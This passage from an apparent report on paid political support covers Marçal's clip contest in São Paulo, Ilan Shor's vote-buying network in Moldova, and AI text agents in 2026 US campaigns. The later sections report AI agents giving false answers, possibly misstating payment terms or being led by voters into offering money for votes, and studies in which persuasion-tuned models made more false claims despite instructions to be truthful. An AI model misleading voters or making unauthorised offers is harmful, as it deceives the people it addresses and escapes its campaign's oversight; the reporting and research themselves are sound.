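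Relational programs' choice of recruits is the hardest part of them to defend. Relentless and Ossoff started with people who rarely vote, which an employer who wanted reliable political workers would not normally do. A prosecutor could argue that they were partly buying the workers' own votes. The choice also has an innocent explanation. People who don't vote tend to have friends who don't vote, and a party volunteer who has never met those friends may be unable to reach them. On the numbers above, a worker would add five voters among 60 contacts, compared with the one vote she could add herself, unless the conversations are ineffective or made up.

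A class with no conversations afterwards is harder to defend as work. But it would be an expensive way to buy votes, since a PAC that paid every attendee $25 and raised turnout by as much as Panagopoulos did with the same sum would spend roughly $580 per additional voter. The class makes more sense as training, or as a way of paying people to listen to an attempt to persuade them. Federal law does not clearly forbid paying for attention. Attending a class is not a step in casting a ballot, and if the class changes a person's mind, the argument persuaded her and the $25 only got her to attend. A prosecutor would answer, quoting McAdams, that the PAC paid for the hour because it wanted the vote.

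Relentless's logs would largely settle whether the PAC was paying for training. If nearly everyone who took the $25 went on to contact friends, it was. If hardly anyone did, the PAC was paying people who seldom vote to sit through a campaign pitch, and McAdams's description of that as "gray" is about right.

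## Pablo Marçal's cash contest for video clips in Brazil

Pablo Marçal, a businessman and self-help author, used a cash contest in his 2024 campaign for mayor of São Paulo, Brazil's largest city. Supporters cut short clips from his videos, interviews and debates and posted them from their own social media accounts. A relational program pays every worker who logs her conversations, but this contest paid only the people whose clips drew the most views, however many took part. The clippers organized on Discord, a chat service where groups run their own channels, in a community called Cortes do Pablo Marçal ("Pablo Marçal Clips").

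Marçal had good reason to rely on clips, because his small party, the PRTB, got none of the free television and radio advertising time that Brazil gives parties. *Bandeirantismo cibernético e o arrivismo político de Pablo Marçal* (Azevedo Junior and Lopes, 2026) reports that he had 12.7 million Instagram followers, while the mayor, Ricardo Nunes, had about 1 million. It also describes how he used televised debates to stage fights that would spread online. At one debate a rival hit him with a chair. Marçal left in an ambulance and later admitted that the ride had been for show.

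### How a ranking buys so many posts

Prizes reached R$70,000 (about $13,000 at the time), and the clips drew 650 million views, according to a September 2024 report in the newspaper O Globo that Azevedo Junior and Lopes cite.

Like a turnout lottery, a contest has a fixed cost. If 1,000 people each post 20 clips hoping to win a share of R$70,000, the campaign gets 20,000 clips at R$3.50 each. A ranking also gives people a reason to keep posting, because anyone who stops will fall behind. If everyone doubles their output, nobody's chance of winning changes, but the campaign gets 40,000 clips at R$1.75 each.

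Ranking clips by views also means the campaign doesn't have to predict which ones will spread. Thousands of people try different moments, captions and edits, the platforms' recommendation systems push a few of the clips to large audiences, and the campaign pays only for those. But a misleading clip earns as much as a fair one with the same number of views, and insults usually spread further than housing policy. Azevedo Junior and Lopes found that clips in the race were often taken out of context, which the contest could have encouraged without anyone in the campaign asking for it.

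The views were very cheap. Even if Marçal's side paid out ten times the top prize, 650 million views would have cost about R$1.08 per thousand. But that total is roughly 70 views for each of São Paulo's approximately 9.3 million registered voters, and many of the views must have come from people elsewhere in Brazil who couldn't vote for him.

It is unknown whether the clips won Marçal votes. He finished third with 1,719,274 votes, missing the runoff by less than one percent of the valid vote, so even a small gain could have put him in it. But he was already famous online before the campaign began, and nobody has separated the effect of the contest from that of his fame.

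### What viewers could not see

Viewers of a clip saw an ordinary account praising a candidate. Its owner might have been a devoted supporter, a teenager in another state who wanted the R$70,000, or both. Most clippers won nothing, so most of the clips were, strictly speaking, unpaid, though each gave its maker a chance at a prize.

People judge a candidate partly by how many others seem to like him. Viewers can discount a television ad because it carries a sponsor's name. In paid relational organizing, a person contacted by a friend can at least ask whether somebody is paying the friend. A stranger watching a ten-second video has nobody to ask, and a thousand accounts posting about the same man look like a movement. The contest made it impossible to tell how much of Marçal's support was real, though some surely was, since money alone would not explain why people chose his contest over other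 ways to earn it.

### An order that did not stop the contest

Brazil has separate electoral courts that run elections and try disputes about them. In late August 2024, about six weeks before the vote, one of these courts suspended Marçal's social media accounts. He opened new ones, which his audience could follow within seconds. By August 25 the new accounts had 2 million followers, and one later passed 4 million.

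The court had also ordered him to suspend his activity on Discord. The clip community stayed active anyway, and the trial judge later found that Marçal had encouraged the clippers to keep doing whatever needed to be done, A Gazeta do Amapá reported. The judge fined him R$420,000 for disobeying the order.

The fine equals six top prizes, or about a quarter of one percent of the R$169.5 million in assets Marçal had declared to the electoral authorities. A candidate that rich could treat it as a campaign expense. The São Paulo court acted before the election, unlike the Wisconsin courts that turned down Josh Kaul, but its order, backed by a small fine, did not end the contest.

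### One count out of three

In April 2025 Judge Antonio Maria Patiño Zorz convicted Marçal of misusing the media, abusing economic power, and illegally raising and spending campaign money, and barred him from running for office for eight years. The PSB, a rival party, had brought the case along with a public prosecutor. The civil suit against Musk in Wisconsin failed for lack of standing, but in Brazil a competing party can sue and has a strong incentive to do so.

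The same judge had already convicted Marçal in February 2025 in a different case. Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that he had offered political support to city council candidates in return for donations to his own campaign. News reports often confuse the two cases.

On December 4, 2025, the regional electoral court of São Paulo dropped two of the three counts in the clip case but kept the conviction for misuse of the media, the eight-year ban and the fine. Ministério Público Eleitoral's *Impugnação, com pedido de tutela de urgência, ao registro de candidatura* (2026), a filing by Brazil's electoral prosecutors, quotes the offense as promoting contests with prizes to encourage people to produce and mass-distribute electoral content online.

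Both of the dropped counts depend on money. To prove illegal spending, prosecutors have to trace who paid and whether the campaign declared it. For economic abuse, they have to show that the sums were large enough to distort the race. The surviving media count rests on the offer of prizes and the flood of clips, which were both public. This difference in proof may explain why only that count survived, though this is an inference. If so, the media count would also be the most useful one against future contests, because an organizer can hide payments behind companies and intermediaries but has to advertise the contest to get anyone to enter.

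Three judges, Regis de Castilho, Domitila Manssur and Mairan Maia Júnior, would have dismissed the whole case and lifted the fine and the interim orders. Regional electoral courts have seven members, so one more vote would have cleared Marçal. The best argument for their side, whether or not they relied on it, is that once the money counts are dismissed, the case is only about many citizens saying they like a candidate, which they are entitled to do. I am more convinced by the reply that they did so in response to a prize that viewers didn't know about, but a standard as loose as "misuse" makes it hard for a campaign to know in advance what is allowed. A candidate who thanks volunteers with T-shirts is also rewarding them for their support, and few people would want to ban him for it.

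Marçal then asked the court to clarify its ruling, a common step in Brazil before a further appeal. On August 5, 2026, the court refused, finding no contradiction or omission in the ruling and concluding that he was trying to reargue the case. *Pablo Marçal Loses Two More Appeals and Stays Barred to 2032* (Fonseca, 2026) reported further defeats that month. The court's president also refused to admit a special appeal, according to Brasil de Fato's *TRE-SP nega recurso de Marçal e mantém inelegibilidade* (2026).

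### The 2026 presidential campaign

Marçal nonetheless registered as the PRTB's candidate for president, and on August 19, 2026, electoral prosecutors challenged his registration before the Superior Electoral Court, Brazil's highest electoral court.

Under Brazilian law, a ban takes effect once a panel of judges has upheld the conviction, even if appeals are still pending. But the provision the prosecutors invoked mentions only abuse of "economic or political" power, and the regional court had dropped the finding of economic abuse. The Ministério Público Eleitoral called the wording imperfect and cited a 2014 decision in which the Superior Electoral Court held that misuse of the media is enough on its own for a ban. Without that precedent, Marçal could have argued that winning on the money counts made him eligible again.

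The ban runs for eight years from the election in which the offense took place, so it ends on October 6, 2032. Brazil votes on the first Sunday in October, which in 2032 is the 3rd, three days before the ban ends. Unless the election date changes, Marçal will miss that year's municipal elections, as well as the elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030.

Separately from the clips, the prosecutors argued that Marçal had not joined his party, the PRTB, in time to run. A candidate must have belonged to his party for six months before the election, so Marçal had to be a member by April 4. Official records showed him in another party, União Brasil, from March 6, and on April 12 a newspaper published an interview in which he said, "I am from União." A local judge had provisionally accepted a PRTB membership form dated April 4. The prosecutors replied that a form backed only by the party's word is not proof,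 because a party can write one at any time.

Brazilian law normally lets a candidate keep campaigning, use free airtime and stay on the voting machines while a court considers his registration. The prosecutors asked the court to cut Marçal off from public campaign money, free airtime and debates immediately, without waiting for his defense. They argued that money spent on a candidate who could not legally run would come at the expense of those who could. The court suspended Marçal's campaign, having made a similar order in 2022 against Roberto Jefferson, another presidential candidate.

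On September 11 all seven judges voted to reject Marçal's registration. According to Leones (2026), in *TSE forma maioria pela rejeição do registro de candidatura de Pablo Marçal*, the reporting judge, Estela Aranha, had considered both his ineligibility and the doubts about his party membership. By September 16 his running mate had replaced him on the ticket.

### Did the clips cost him the race?

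News reports give different reasons for Marçal's absence from the ballot. O Dia's *Marçal é substituído por vice na chapa ao Planalto* (2026) mentions only his party membership. IstoÉ's *Pablo Marçal* (2026) cites both his party membership and a ban on his candidacy, but traces the ban to the case about endorsements and donations. The prosecutors' filing relies only on the clip contest conviction, and Verenicz's *Como os “campeonatos de cortes” deixaram Pablo Marçal inelegível até 2032* (2026) also names the contests as the cause. The filing is the better guide because prosecutors used it to ask the court to apply the ban.

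Marçal might well have lost his place in the presidential race over party membership alone, but that problem applied only to a 2026 candidacy for the PRTB. The ruling on the clips stood in the way of União Brasil's plans for him. In July a poll for a Senate seat in São Paulo had put him third, with 9 percent, as a member of that party. Its lawyers had been trying to restore his right to run, and its leaders hoped he would stand for Congress or the state legislature and bring in votes for the rest of the party's list.

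### Punishing the conduct instead of the purchase

Under Brazilian law, the question is whether the candidate competed unfairly, so the law can cover payments for acts other than voting, such as posting videos. No court in the clip case had to find that anyone sold a vote, registered for money or changed their mind because of a video. The US statutes on paying voters would probably not cover Marçal's contest, because it rewarded people for posting videos, whether or not they voted.

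The sanction is also much heavier than a fine, especially for a candidate rich enough to shrug off R$420,000. If Marçal had won in 2024, the courts could have removed him from office under the same law. He lost, but the ban still kept him from using the following he had built to run for another office. No American authority has imposed a penalty this severe on Musk.

Barring a candidate is also a serious thing to do to voters. By one vote, a regional court kept a man whom 1.7 million people had voted for off the ballot for eight years, under a rule that does not define how much paid support is too much. The Superior Electoral Court ruled 705 days after the São Paulo election, an even longer wait than in Wisconsin. The delay mattered less in Brazil only because Marçal wanted to run again. A ban on running for office would mean little to a donor in Musk's position, who spends his money on other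 people's campaigns.

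## The bots and payment apps used to buy political support in Moldova

Brazil's courts could punish Marçal because he lived there and wanted to run again. Ilan Shor, who organized a larger scheme in Moldova, lives in Moscow, and Russia refuses to extradite him. Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, holds him responsible for the theft of about $1 billion from its banks in 2014. He fled house arrest in 2019, and a Moldovan court later sentenced him in absentia to 15 years in prison.

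On October 20, 2024, Moldovans voted on whether to add the goal of joining the European Union to their constitution and whether to re-elect Maia Sandu, the pro-European president. Shor's network paid people to oppose both. In 2025 it paid people to post and protest ahead of a parliamentary election. In both years, software enrolled many of the participants, assigned tasks and moved money. Almost all of this was ordinary automation, meaning programs that follow steps fixed in advance. AI had a small role in 2025 and no documented role in 2024.

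### A chatbot with a pay scale

Three weeks before the referendum, Shor announced a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram to recruit paid "ambassadors" against the EU. *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, lists the chatbot's rates. Registering earned 500 lei ($28), and "completing minimal tasks" earned 2,000 lei. Each Facebook post earned another 150 lei, for up to ten posts a month.

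The chatbot collected each user's phone number and location, then a photo of an identity document and a facial scan. It did not need to understand what anyone typed. After accepting the terms, the user became a "volunteer" for Evrazia, a Russian nonprofit tied to Shor. A few days later, the user received a message that Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions, was opening an account in their name.

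Shor said Evrazia was simply hiring people and paying them "salaries" to explain the advantages of Russia's trade bloc, according to OCCRP's *A Russian Non-Profit Interferes in Moldova’s EU Referendum* (2024). American organizers who pay people to talk to their friends defend it the same way, and they can be right. But Shor's chatbot also offered 5,000 lei ($280) if most voters at the user's polling station rejected the EU and backed his candidate, which is payment for votes regardless of what the contract calls it.

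The bonus also partly got around the secret ballot, because officials publish each polling station's totals and the network could check them without seeing anyone's ballot. A single vote hardly changes a total, so the bonus mainly rewarded people for influencing their neighbors' votes. Police also described a cruder check, in which voters photographed their ballots for local coordinators.

### 138,000 accounts and a margin of 0.7 points

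On October 3, Moldova's police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, said that 130,000 people had received more than $15 million from Russia in September. After the vote, police put the total since April at about $39 million, sent to 138,000 accounts, according to DW's *Moldovan police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls* (2024). That is roughly $280 per account. Police also said that a vote had cost about €100 and that the number of account holders equaled more than a tenth of the people who voted inside the country.

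These figures came from the police of a government whose president was running for re-election. Shor wrote, "You're counting like preschoolers," bragging that the figures were too low. He did not otherwise dispute them.

The referendum passed with 50.35 percent, a much narrower win than polls had predicted. About 1.5 million people voted, so if one in ten account holders switched from yes to no for the money, the payments cut the winning margin from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.7. If only one in a hundred switched, the payments cut it by about a fifth of a point. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The gap between the polls and the result doesn't settle the question, because the polls may have missed people who were unwilling to tell a stranger that they opposed the EU.

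Many recipients probably needed no persuading. When an undercover reporter asked to join one village group, its leader told her she needed a local address, then added, "Anyway, you won't vote for Maia Sandu." As in Nichter's Argentine data, some of the money seems to have gone to people who already supported the payer's side and might at most have stayed home without it.

### What people still did by hand

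The reporter was Măriuța Nistor of the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă. She and her colleague Natalia Zaharescu spent four months in the network in 2024 under false names, and the European Press Prize published their account in English. The newspaper's technical team made Nistor a fake identity card with image-editing software. Promsvyazbank accepted the card and opened an account she had not requested, so the identity checks were weaker than the forms suggested.

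The chatbot relied heavily on human helpers. In the village of Dobrogea, mostly elderly recruits turned up reluctantly with their phones and identity cards, and activists helped them register. In a Chișinău office, staff typed in the details of people waiting in line. Recruiters earned a bonus for each supporter they brought in.

Nistor also had trouble getting paid. Moldova's security service had told mobile operators to block the bank's app, so a contact in Moscow advised her to use a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from. Her first payment was 15,000 rubles, worth about 2,700 lei. After a middleman converted it into cash, 2,300 lei remained, and the village leader kept 1,000 of that as her commission. Nistor received 1,300 lei, less than half of the amount sent from Moscow.

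The day before the election, Zaharescu's group leader told her by phone to support Victoria Furtună for president. On election day, the leader demanded that each activist report how many supporters had voted by 3:45 p.m. The leader had said that an observer would send her turnout figures every three hours, and that if they fell short of the number registered, "it means people are lying." Although the network had photographs, phone numbers and bank accounts for its supporters, it still relied on local bosses to get them to the polls.

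### Taito and the protest bot

In 2025 the network added Taito, an app that runs on Telegram. Users submitted photos of their identity documents, a phone number and a video of their face, according to StopFake's *How is A7, a company owned by Moldovan oligarch Ilan Șor, helping*. They could then sign up for protests or declare that they intended to vote for a particular candidate. Coordinators gave instructions in chat rooms. Users received money for these activities. If the payments covered the declarations, the network was paying for promises to vote for particular candidates.

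Moldova Live's *Shor’s New Vote-Buying Scheme*, which relays a report by the Moldovan outlet deschide.md, describes a smaller inner group. The network trained and tested 242 "Top Activists," gave each an ID code and paid each 15,000 lei ($850) a month to oversee ten supporters. The documents they signed in the Taito app required them to attend every protest and rally, and the app prompted them to confirm their obedience to the bloc's leaders. This account relies on unnamed insiders, but the pay is plausible because it is only a little above Moldova's median monthly wage, which the German Marshall Fund's *Hybrid Threats to Democratic Processes in the EU’s Eastern Neighborhood* puts at €650.

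The money passed through more steps than in 2024. Police said the network converted rubles into cryptocurrency, then dollars, then lei, and paid people in cash or on a card, while Taito showed them their upcoming payments. The cryptocurrency analysis firm Elliptic also described a Telegram bot that checked users' identities and paid them in Toncoin, a cryptocurrency closely linked to Telegram.

In August Shor promised $3,000 a month, about four times the median wage, to anyone who joined protests in Chișinău. *Interfering from Exile*, by Nazari, Kubś and colleagues, describes the bot that handled sign-ups. It collected passport details, a phone number, a location and an image of the user's face. Participants then had to broadcast their live location during the protest, which would let organizers confirm attendance without a local boss to count people. The rallies still disappointed the network,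 and one of its organizers admitted that the August 23 rally had not worked. People may have feared arrest or doubted they would be paid.

### Two hundred paid posters

The other paid program of 2025, InfoLider, recruited people to post on TikTok and Facebook. In Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)*, an organizer, whom participants called a curator, told Nistor that the monthly plan was about 100 posts. Completing 81 percent or more earned 3,000 lei, and completing 30 to 40 percent earned 600. Participants sent a link to each post to a Telegram bot, which kept count.

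People checked the links. In June, Nistor submitted 29 and the checkers approved 26. She received 70 USDT, a digital token that Tether issues and keeps worth one dollar. The checkers had reason to be careful, because some participants were resubmitting old posts as new work. One curator explained that recipes would not count, since every post needed a political, social or news angle.

According to a curator, staff phoned 22,000 activists and sympathizers to find a little over 200 reliable participants. In late August the pay did not arrive, and a curator blamed errors in the transfer lists. Participants complained ("Honestly, I no longer feel like working"), and the curators stopped giving out assignments until September 10, less than three weeks before the election.

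DFRLab's *Paid to post* counted 253 accounts in the operation, with 28,708 posts and more than 55 million views. That is about 23 views per resident of Moldova, but the total overstates how much attention the posts got, because participants were told to like, share and comment on each other's work. Paying 200 posters 3,000 lei each would have cost about $34,000 a month, or at most around $5 per thousand views over the eight months before the election. Marçal's contest in São Paulo cost far less per view because it paid only the winners.

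The participants were also easy to redirect. Two weeks before the vote, curators moved some of them from the Victory Bloc, Shor's alliance of pro-Russian parties, to Furtună's party, Moldova Mare, and told them to delete every trace of the bloc from their accounts. When Nistor asked, the curator said the pay would stay the same.

### What ChatGPT was for

Two undercover investigations found participants using AI to help write posts. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a curator recommended that participants use ChatGPT to reword the texts they received, so that hundreds of posts would not be identical. *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) reports that a BBC reporter who joined with 34 other recruits got similar training, and that the organizers also warned recruits against using too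 much AI because posts should feel "organic."

Rewording the posts helped hide the coordination, because platforms look for identical posts to find coordinated accounts. But the curators weakened this protection by requiring exact hashtags, some deliberately misspelled so that they could measure each campaign's reach. The hashtags also helped investigators match posts to instructions.

Neither investigation found that AI chose recruits, talked to them, approved links or decided payments. People made the calls, ran the evening training sessions and judged the posts. One curator, "Adam," told participants that the project should become a bot farm that looked like several people sharing the news. For this he wanted people whose accounts seemed to belong to real users, and in January he had advised each trainee to keep three accounts they wouldn't mind losing. ChatGPT could rewrite a paragraph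 for free, but the network still paid people to post the text.

### Following the money

Most of what outsiders know about the scheme's methods comes from reporters who joined it. The payments confirmed that the posts were paid work, but when Nistor tried to trace the sender of her 70 USDT, she found that someone had taken care to leave no trail.

Cernăuțeanu nonetheless warned recipients that "every transaction leaves a trace," and both are right. Public ledgers record each USDT transfer and the sending and receiving addresses, but not who owns the addresses. An investigator can follow the money between addresses but needs other evidence, such as a seized phone, an informant or a leaked file, to name a suspect.

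In September 2025 Elliptic described leaked internal files and chats from A7, a Moscow payments company. Shor owns 51 percent of A7 and Promsvyazbank owns the rest. According to Elliptic, the chats showed that Shor's companies had financed influence campaigns in Moldova, and wallets linked to the group had handled $8 billion over 18 months in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. United24 Media reported that the funds helped build an app that paid political activists.

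The $8 billion does not measure election spending. *To Evade Sanctions, the Kremlin Turns to a Convicted Money Launderer* (Thomas, 2025) reports that A7's main business is helping Russian companies pay foreign suppliers despite sanctions, and that by A7's own figures, 78 percent of its payments went to or came from China. Some of the group's transactions may also be the same money moving in circles. TRM Labs' *The A7 Leaks* estimates that circular transfers made up about $35 billion of the $166 billion in reported transactions in A7A5, the group's ruble-backed token.

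Sandu said that Moldova's anticorruption agency had found a single wallet holding more than €100 million for troll farms, fake media, protests and vote buying. *UK helped detect Russian tycoon's $107M crypto war chest* reported that a discreet joint operation with the British government had exposed and disrupted the fund. The two sums don't quite match, but they probably refer to the same money. The payments that investigators have tied directly to Shor's activists are much smaller. After searches in early September 2025, authorities identified USDT transfers worth just over 3 million lei, or about $170,000.

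The network could protect its funds from seizure by keeping them in A7A5. Tether can freeze USDT in a sanctioned wallet, but nobody outside Russia's reach can freeze A7A5. Smith (2026), in *The Financial Architecture of Election Interference*, explains that users can hold A7A5 until a payment is due, then buy USDT and send it on at once, so authorities have no time to freeze it. Smith found that activists were paid in USDT and other established currencies, which are easier to spend.

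### Fines for sellers and silence from Telegram

The authorities were overwhelmed. "I'm talking about hundreds and thousands of crimes. We just can't do it," a senior police investigator said shortly before the 2024 referendum. The United States had sanctioned Evrazia in September, and the group's chair, a Russian legislator, welcomed the sanctions as proof that it was doing its job. On October 10, Telegram blocked 95 of the network's chatbots but missed the anti-EU bot that Shor had announced eleven days earlier. The network sent users of the blocked bots to that bot, which grew from 16,000 users to more than 20,000. Pages on Meta's platforms had also advertised it, although US sanctions barred Meta from doing business with Shor.

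In 2025, police asked Telegram and the administrators of Taito to stop the illegal payments, explaining that a criminal investigation was under way. "We have not received any response," Cernăuțeanu said, according to Radio Moldova's *Russia's 'vote-buying' attempts in Moldova evolve with new app*. Britain, the United States and the European Union all sanctioned A7 that year, but the company kept operating.

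Most of the people Moldovan authorities could reach were small recipients. A voter who sold a vote for 1,000 lei risked a fine of up to 37,500 lei (€1,900), and the German Marshall Fund reports vote-buying fines for more than 30,000 people. If all of them were among the 138,000 account holders of 2024 and got the maximum fine, the fines would average about €410 per account holder, against average receipts of about €260. Even a recipient with no moral objection would then have reason to refuse the next offer. But fines fall hardest on the poorest participants, and someone who reports an offer after accepting it is admitting an offense.

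While Shor remained in Russia, police also pursued the intermediaries. In September 2025 they detained 24 people in about 200 raids over illegal party financing, vote buying and money laundering. In the last week of the campaign, the anticorruption agency seized more than 20 million lei (about €1 million). New laws banned paying people to take part in political activities. Prosecutors are using evidence from the British-Moldovan operation in at least four cases.

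### The 2025 result

Sandu's party kept its majority in parliament on September 28, 2025. The German Marshall Fund credits tougher laws, earlier police action, exposure by journalists and growing public hostility to offers of cash, which it argues together made interference high-risk and low-return. The shift to cryptocurrency fits this account, since the network probably would not have converted money through several steps if its bank transfers had been safe.

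It is unclear how much the enforcement affected the result. In the 2024 referendum, the network could pay people to vote for a single answer, while a parliamentary election splits the government's opponents among several parties. Officials had also refused to register parties tied to Shor. Days before the vote, the election commission excluded another pro-Russian party, Heart of Moldova, over suspected illegal financing, as EDMO (2025) reported. Removing parties may have affected the outcome more than blocking payments did, while doing more harm to voters who wanted those parties without having been paid. Cernăuțeanu himself said the network's emphasis had moved from money in 2024 to disinformation in 2025.

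The network also still had money. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Firms linked to Roman Abramovich revealed to be funding fugitive Moldovan fraudster* (2026) traced loans received by a company that finances Shor's projects, including Evrazia, to firms linked to two Russian oligarchs. One loan exceeded €83 million. By then Shor had been accused of meddling in Armenia's June 2026 election, where the government he opposed also stayed in power.

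## AI conversations with voters in the 2026 midterms

Shor's network in Moldova relied on people to phone potential recruits, but by 2026 American campaigns were texting voters and using AI agents to answer the replies. No public report describes one of these agents offering a voter money. But a campaign that pays people has to find them, explain its terms and answer their questions, and the same software could do that.

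### How a campaign sets up an agent

Convos is one of several companies selling AI conversations with voters. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a client supplies the candidate's biography, platform and event details, and the agent answers from that material. The opening message, or "starter text", is usually a sentence and a question, meant to get a reply.

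In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI responds once the recipient answers, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Federal rules may be part of the reason. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in 2020 that a texting platform is not an autodialer if a person has to send each message by hand. Texts sent with an autodialer generally need the recipient's consent.

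After that, supervisors have little time to step in. Convos' chief executive, Tom Carroll, says its agents respond within 30 seconds, in any language. CMOtech reported that a rival product, IONCandidate, writes in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive or complex exchanges to staff. So people approve the source material and the first text, and they see whatever the software flags. If the software misses an agent's mistake, the voter will probably read it before anyone at the campaign does.

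The agents can also record what voters care about while holding thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. America PAC's petition gave the group names and phone numbers. A text conversation can also reveal a person's views on issues such as police reform.

The number of campaigns that used the tools is unclear because vendors say their clients prefer not to go public. Convos had worked with about 50 campaigns in 2026 by July. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, did speak publicly about using AI, telling CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. Industry data in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) put Republicans about 20 percentage points ahead of Democrats in adopting AI of any kind, so the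 Democratic examples in the news may not be typical.

### About one reply per hundred texts

The clearest numbers come from Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a year after Musk's payments there. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, used Convos to promote the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000, or 0.9 percent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so even if one in ten of those who replied changed their vote, it made no difference to the result.

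Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one per hundred texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia said 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. The figures are compatible if each person received several texts, or if many responses were requests to stop.

With reply rates this low, most of the cost is for texts that people ignore. At an assumed three cents a text, Defend Our Courts would have spent about $33,000 on opening messages, or $3.30 for each person who replied. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) accounted for both getting voters to engage and persuading them. It estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods, though the ordinary methods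 were much easier to scale.

Reply rates could fall further. Apple now filters many political texts out of the main inbox, and voters who are sick of these messages may not reply even if the conversation would be better. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

### False answers and unauthorized promises

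Mert Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters who text with campaign chatbots risk getting false information or promises that the campaign may not endorse. The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, published the warning two days after the midterms.

An earlier AI caller, Ashley, phoned voters for a Pennsylvania congressional candidate ahead of the 2024 elections. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* reports that in a test, Ashley described the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. Carroll says Convos differs from ordinary chatbots because it relies only on its client's data. That should reduce fabrication, but a program that composes its own sentences can still misstate the documents it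 was given.

An unauthorized policy promise is mostly a political problem. If an agent tells a voter that the candidate will raise pensions, *Brown v. Hartlage* suggests that no one has committed a crime. But that decision rested partly on the promise having been public, and a promise in a text thread is private. An agent could promise a man a new road and his neighbor a lower tax bill without either candidate knowing.

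A chatbot could write a voter an offer of something of value, and that offer could fall under the federal ban even if the chatbot had no means of paying, because the ban covers offers. It is harder to say who would be responsible for an offer that no person intended.

This would most likely happen because the agent misdescribed a lawful program. Recruits ask about the terms, as the recipient of Turnout the Vote's text did in 2024. If an agent has 20,000 conversations, a quarter of the voters ask about the money, and it gets the terms wrong once in 500 answers, it would tell ten people something like "yes, you get the $200 after you vote."

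A voter could also push the agent into offering money for a vote. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells texting tools to progressives, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "pretty horrific things". An opponent would want to publish a screenshot of a candidate's bot offering $50 for a vote. Neither kind of offer has yet come to light. A campaign could prevent most such offers by having the software send a fixed, lawyer-approved answer whenever a voter mentions money.

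### What made the AI persuasive

Researchers measure persuasion by the persuasion effect, the percentage-point difference in support between people who received a message and people who did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such test of AI in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

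Training a model specifically to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, which undercuts one of the vendors' common selling points, though answering a question the voter has asked probably does help. The models persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that makes more claims also makes more false ones.

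*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the other large study that appeared in December 2025, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted about 10 points, which is large by the standards of political advertising.

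In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, noted that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a press release on Nature Asia, Nature cautioned that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

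*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders of varying skill. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged texts about it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI's effect was 8.2 points larger than that of randomly recruited laypeople, 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers, and 4.6 points larger than that of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The gap with the debaters narrowed to 4.1 points after they practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place.

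The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. It was no more persuasive than the debaters when the researchers held it to their pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds, which cut its checkable claims from around 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants had almost no ability to tell when a partner was making things up.

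The results for the slowed-down AI are more relevant to campaign texting, because Carroll tells clients to keep messages to about a sentence and few people want to read a 294-word text from a stranger. An agent that sticks to short texts and approved material will make fewer claims, and the experiments suggest it will persuade about as well as a good human. That is still valuable to a campaign that can't find enough good humans to text a million people. But the results also give campaigns a reason to loosen the restrictions, since an agent that said more and checked less would probably persuade more people.

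Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third left after more than a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decay matters less to a campaign that texts voters in the last three weeks before an election, as Defend Our Courts did.

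### Petitions, donations and turnout

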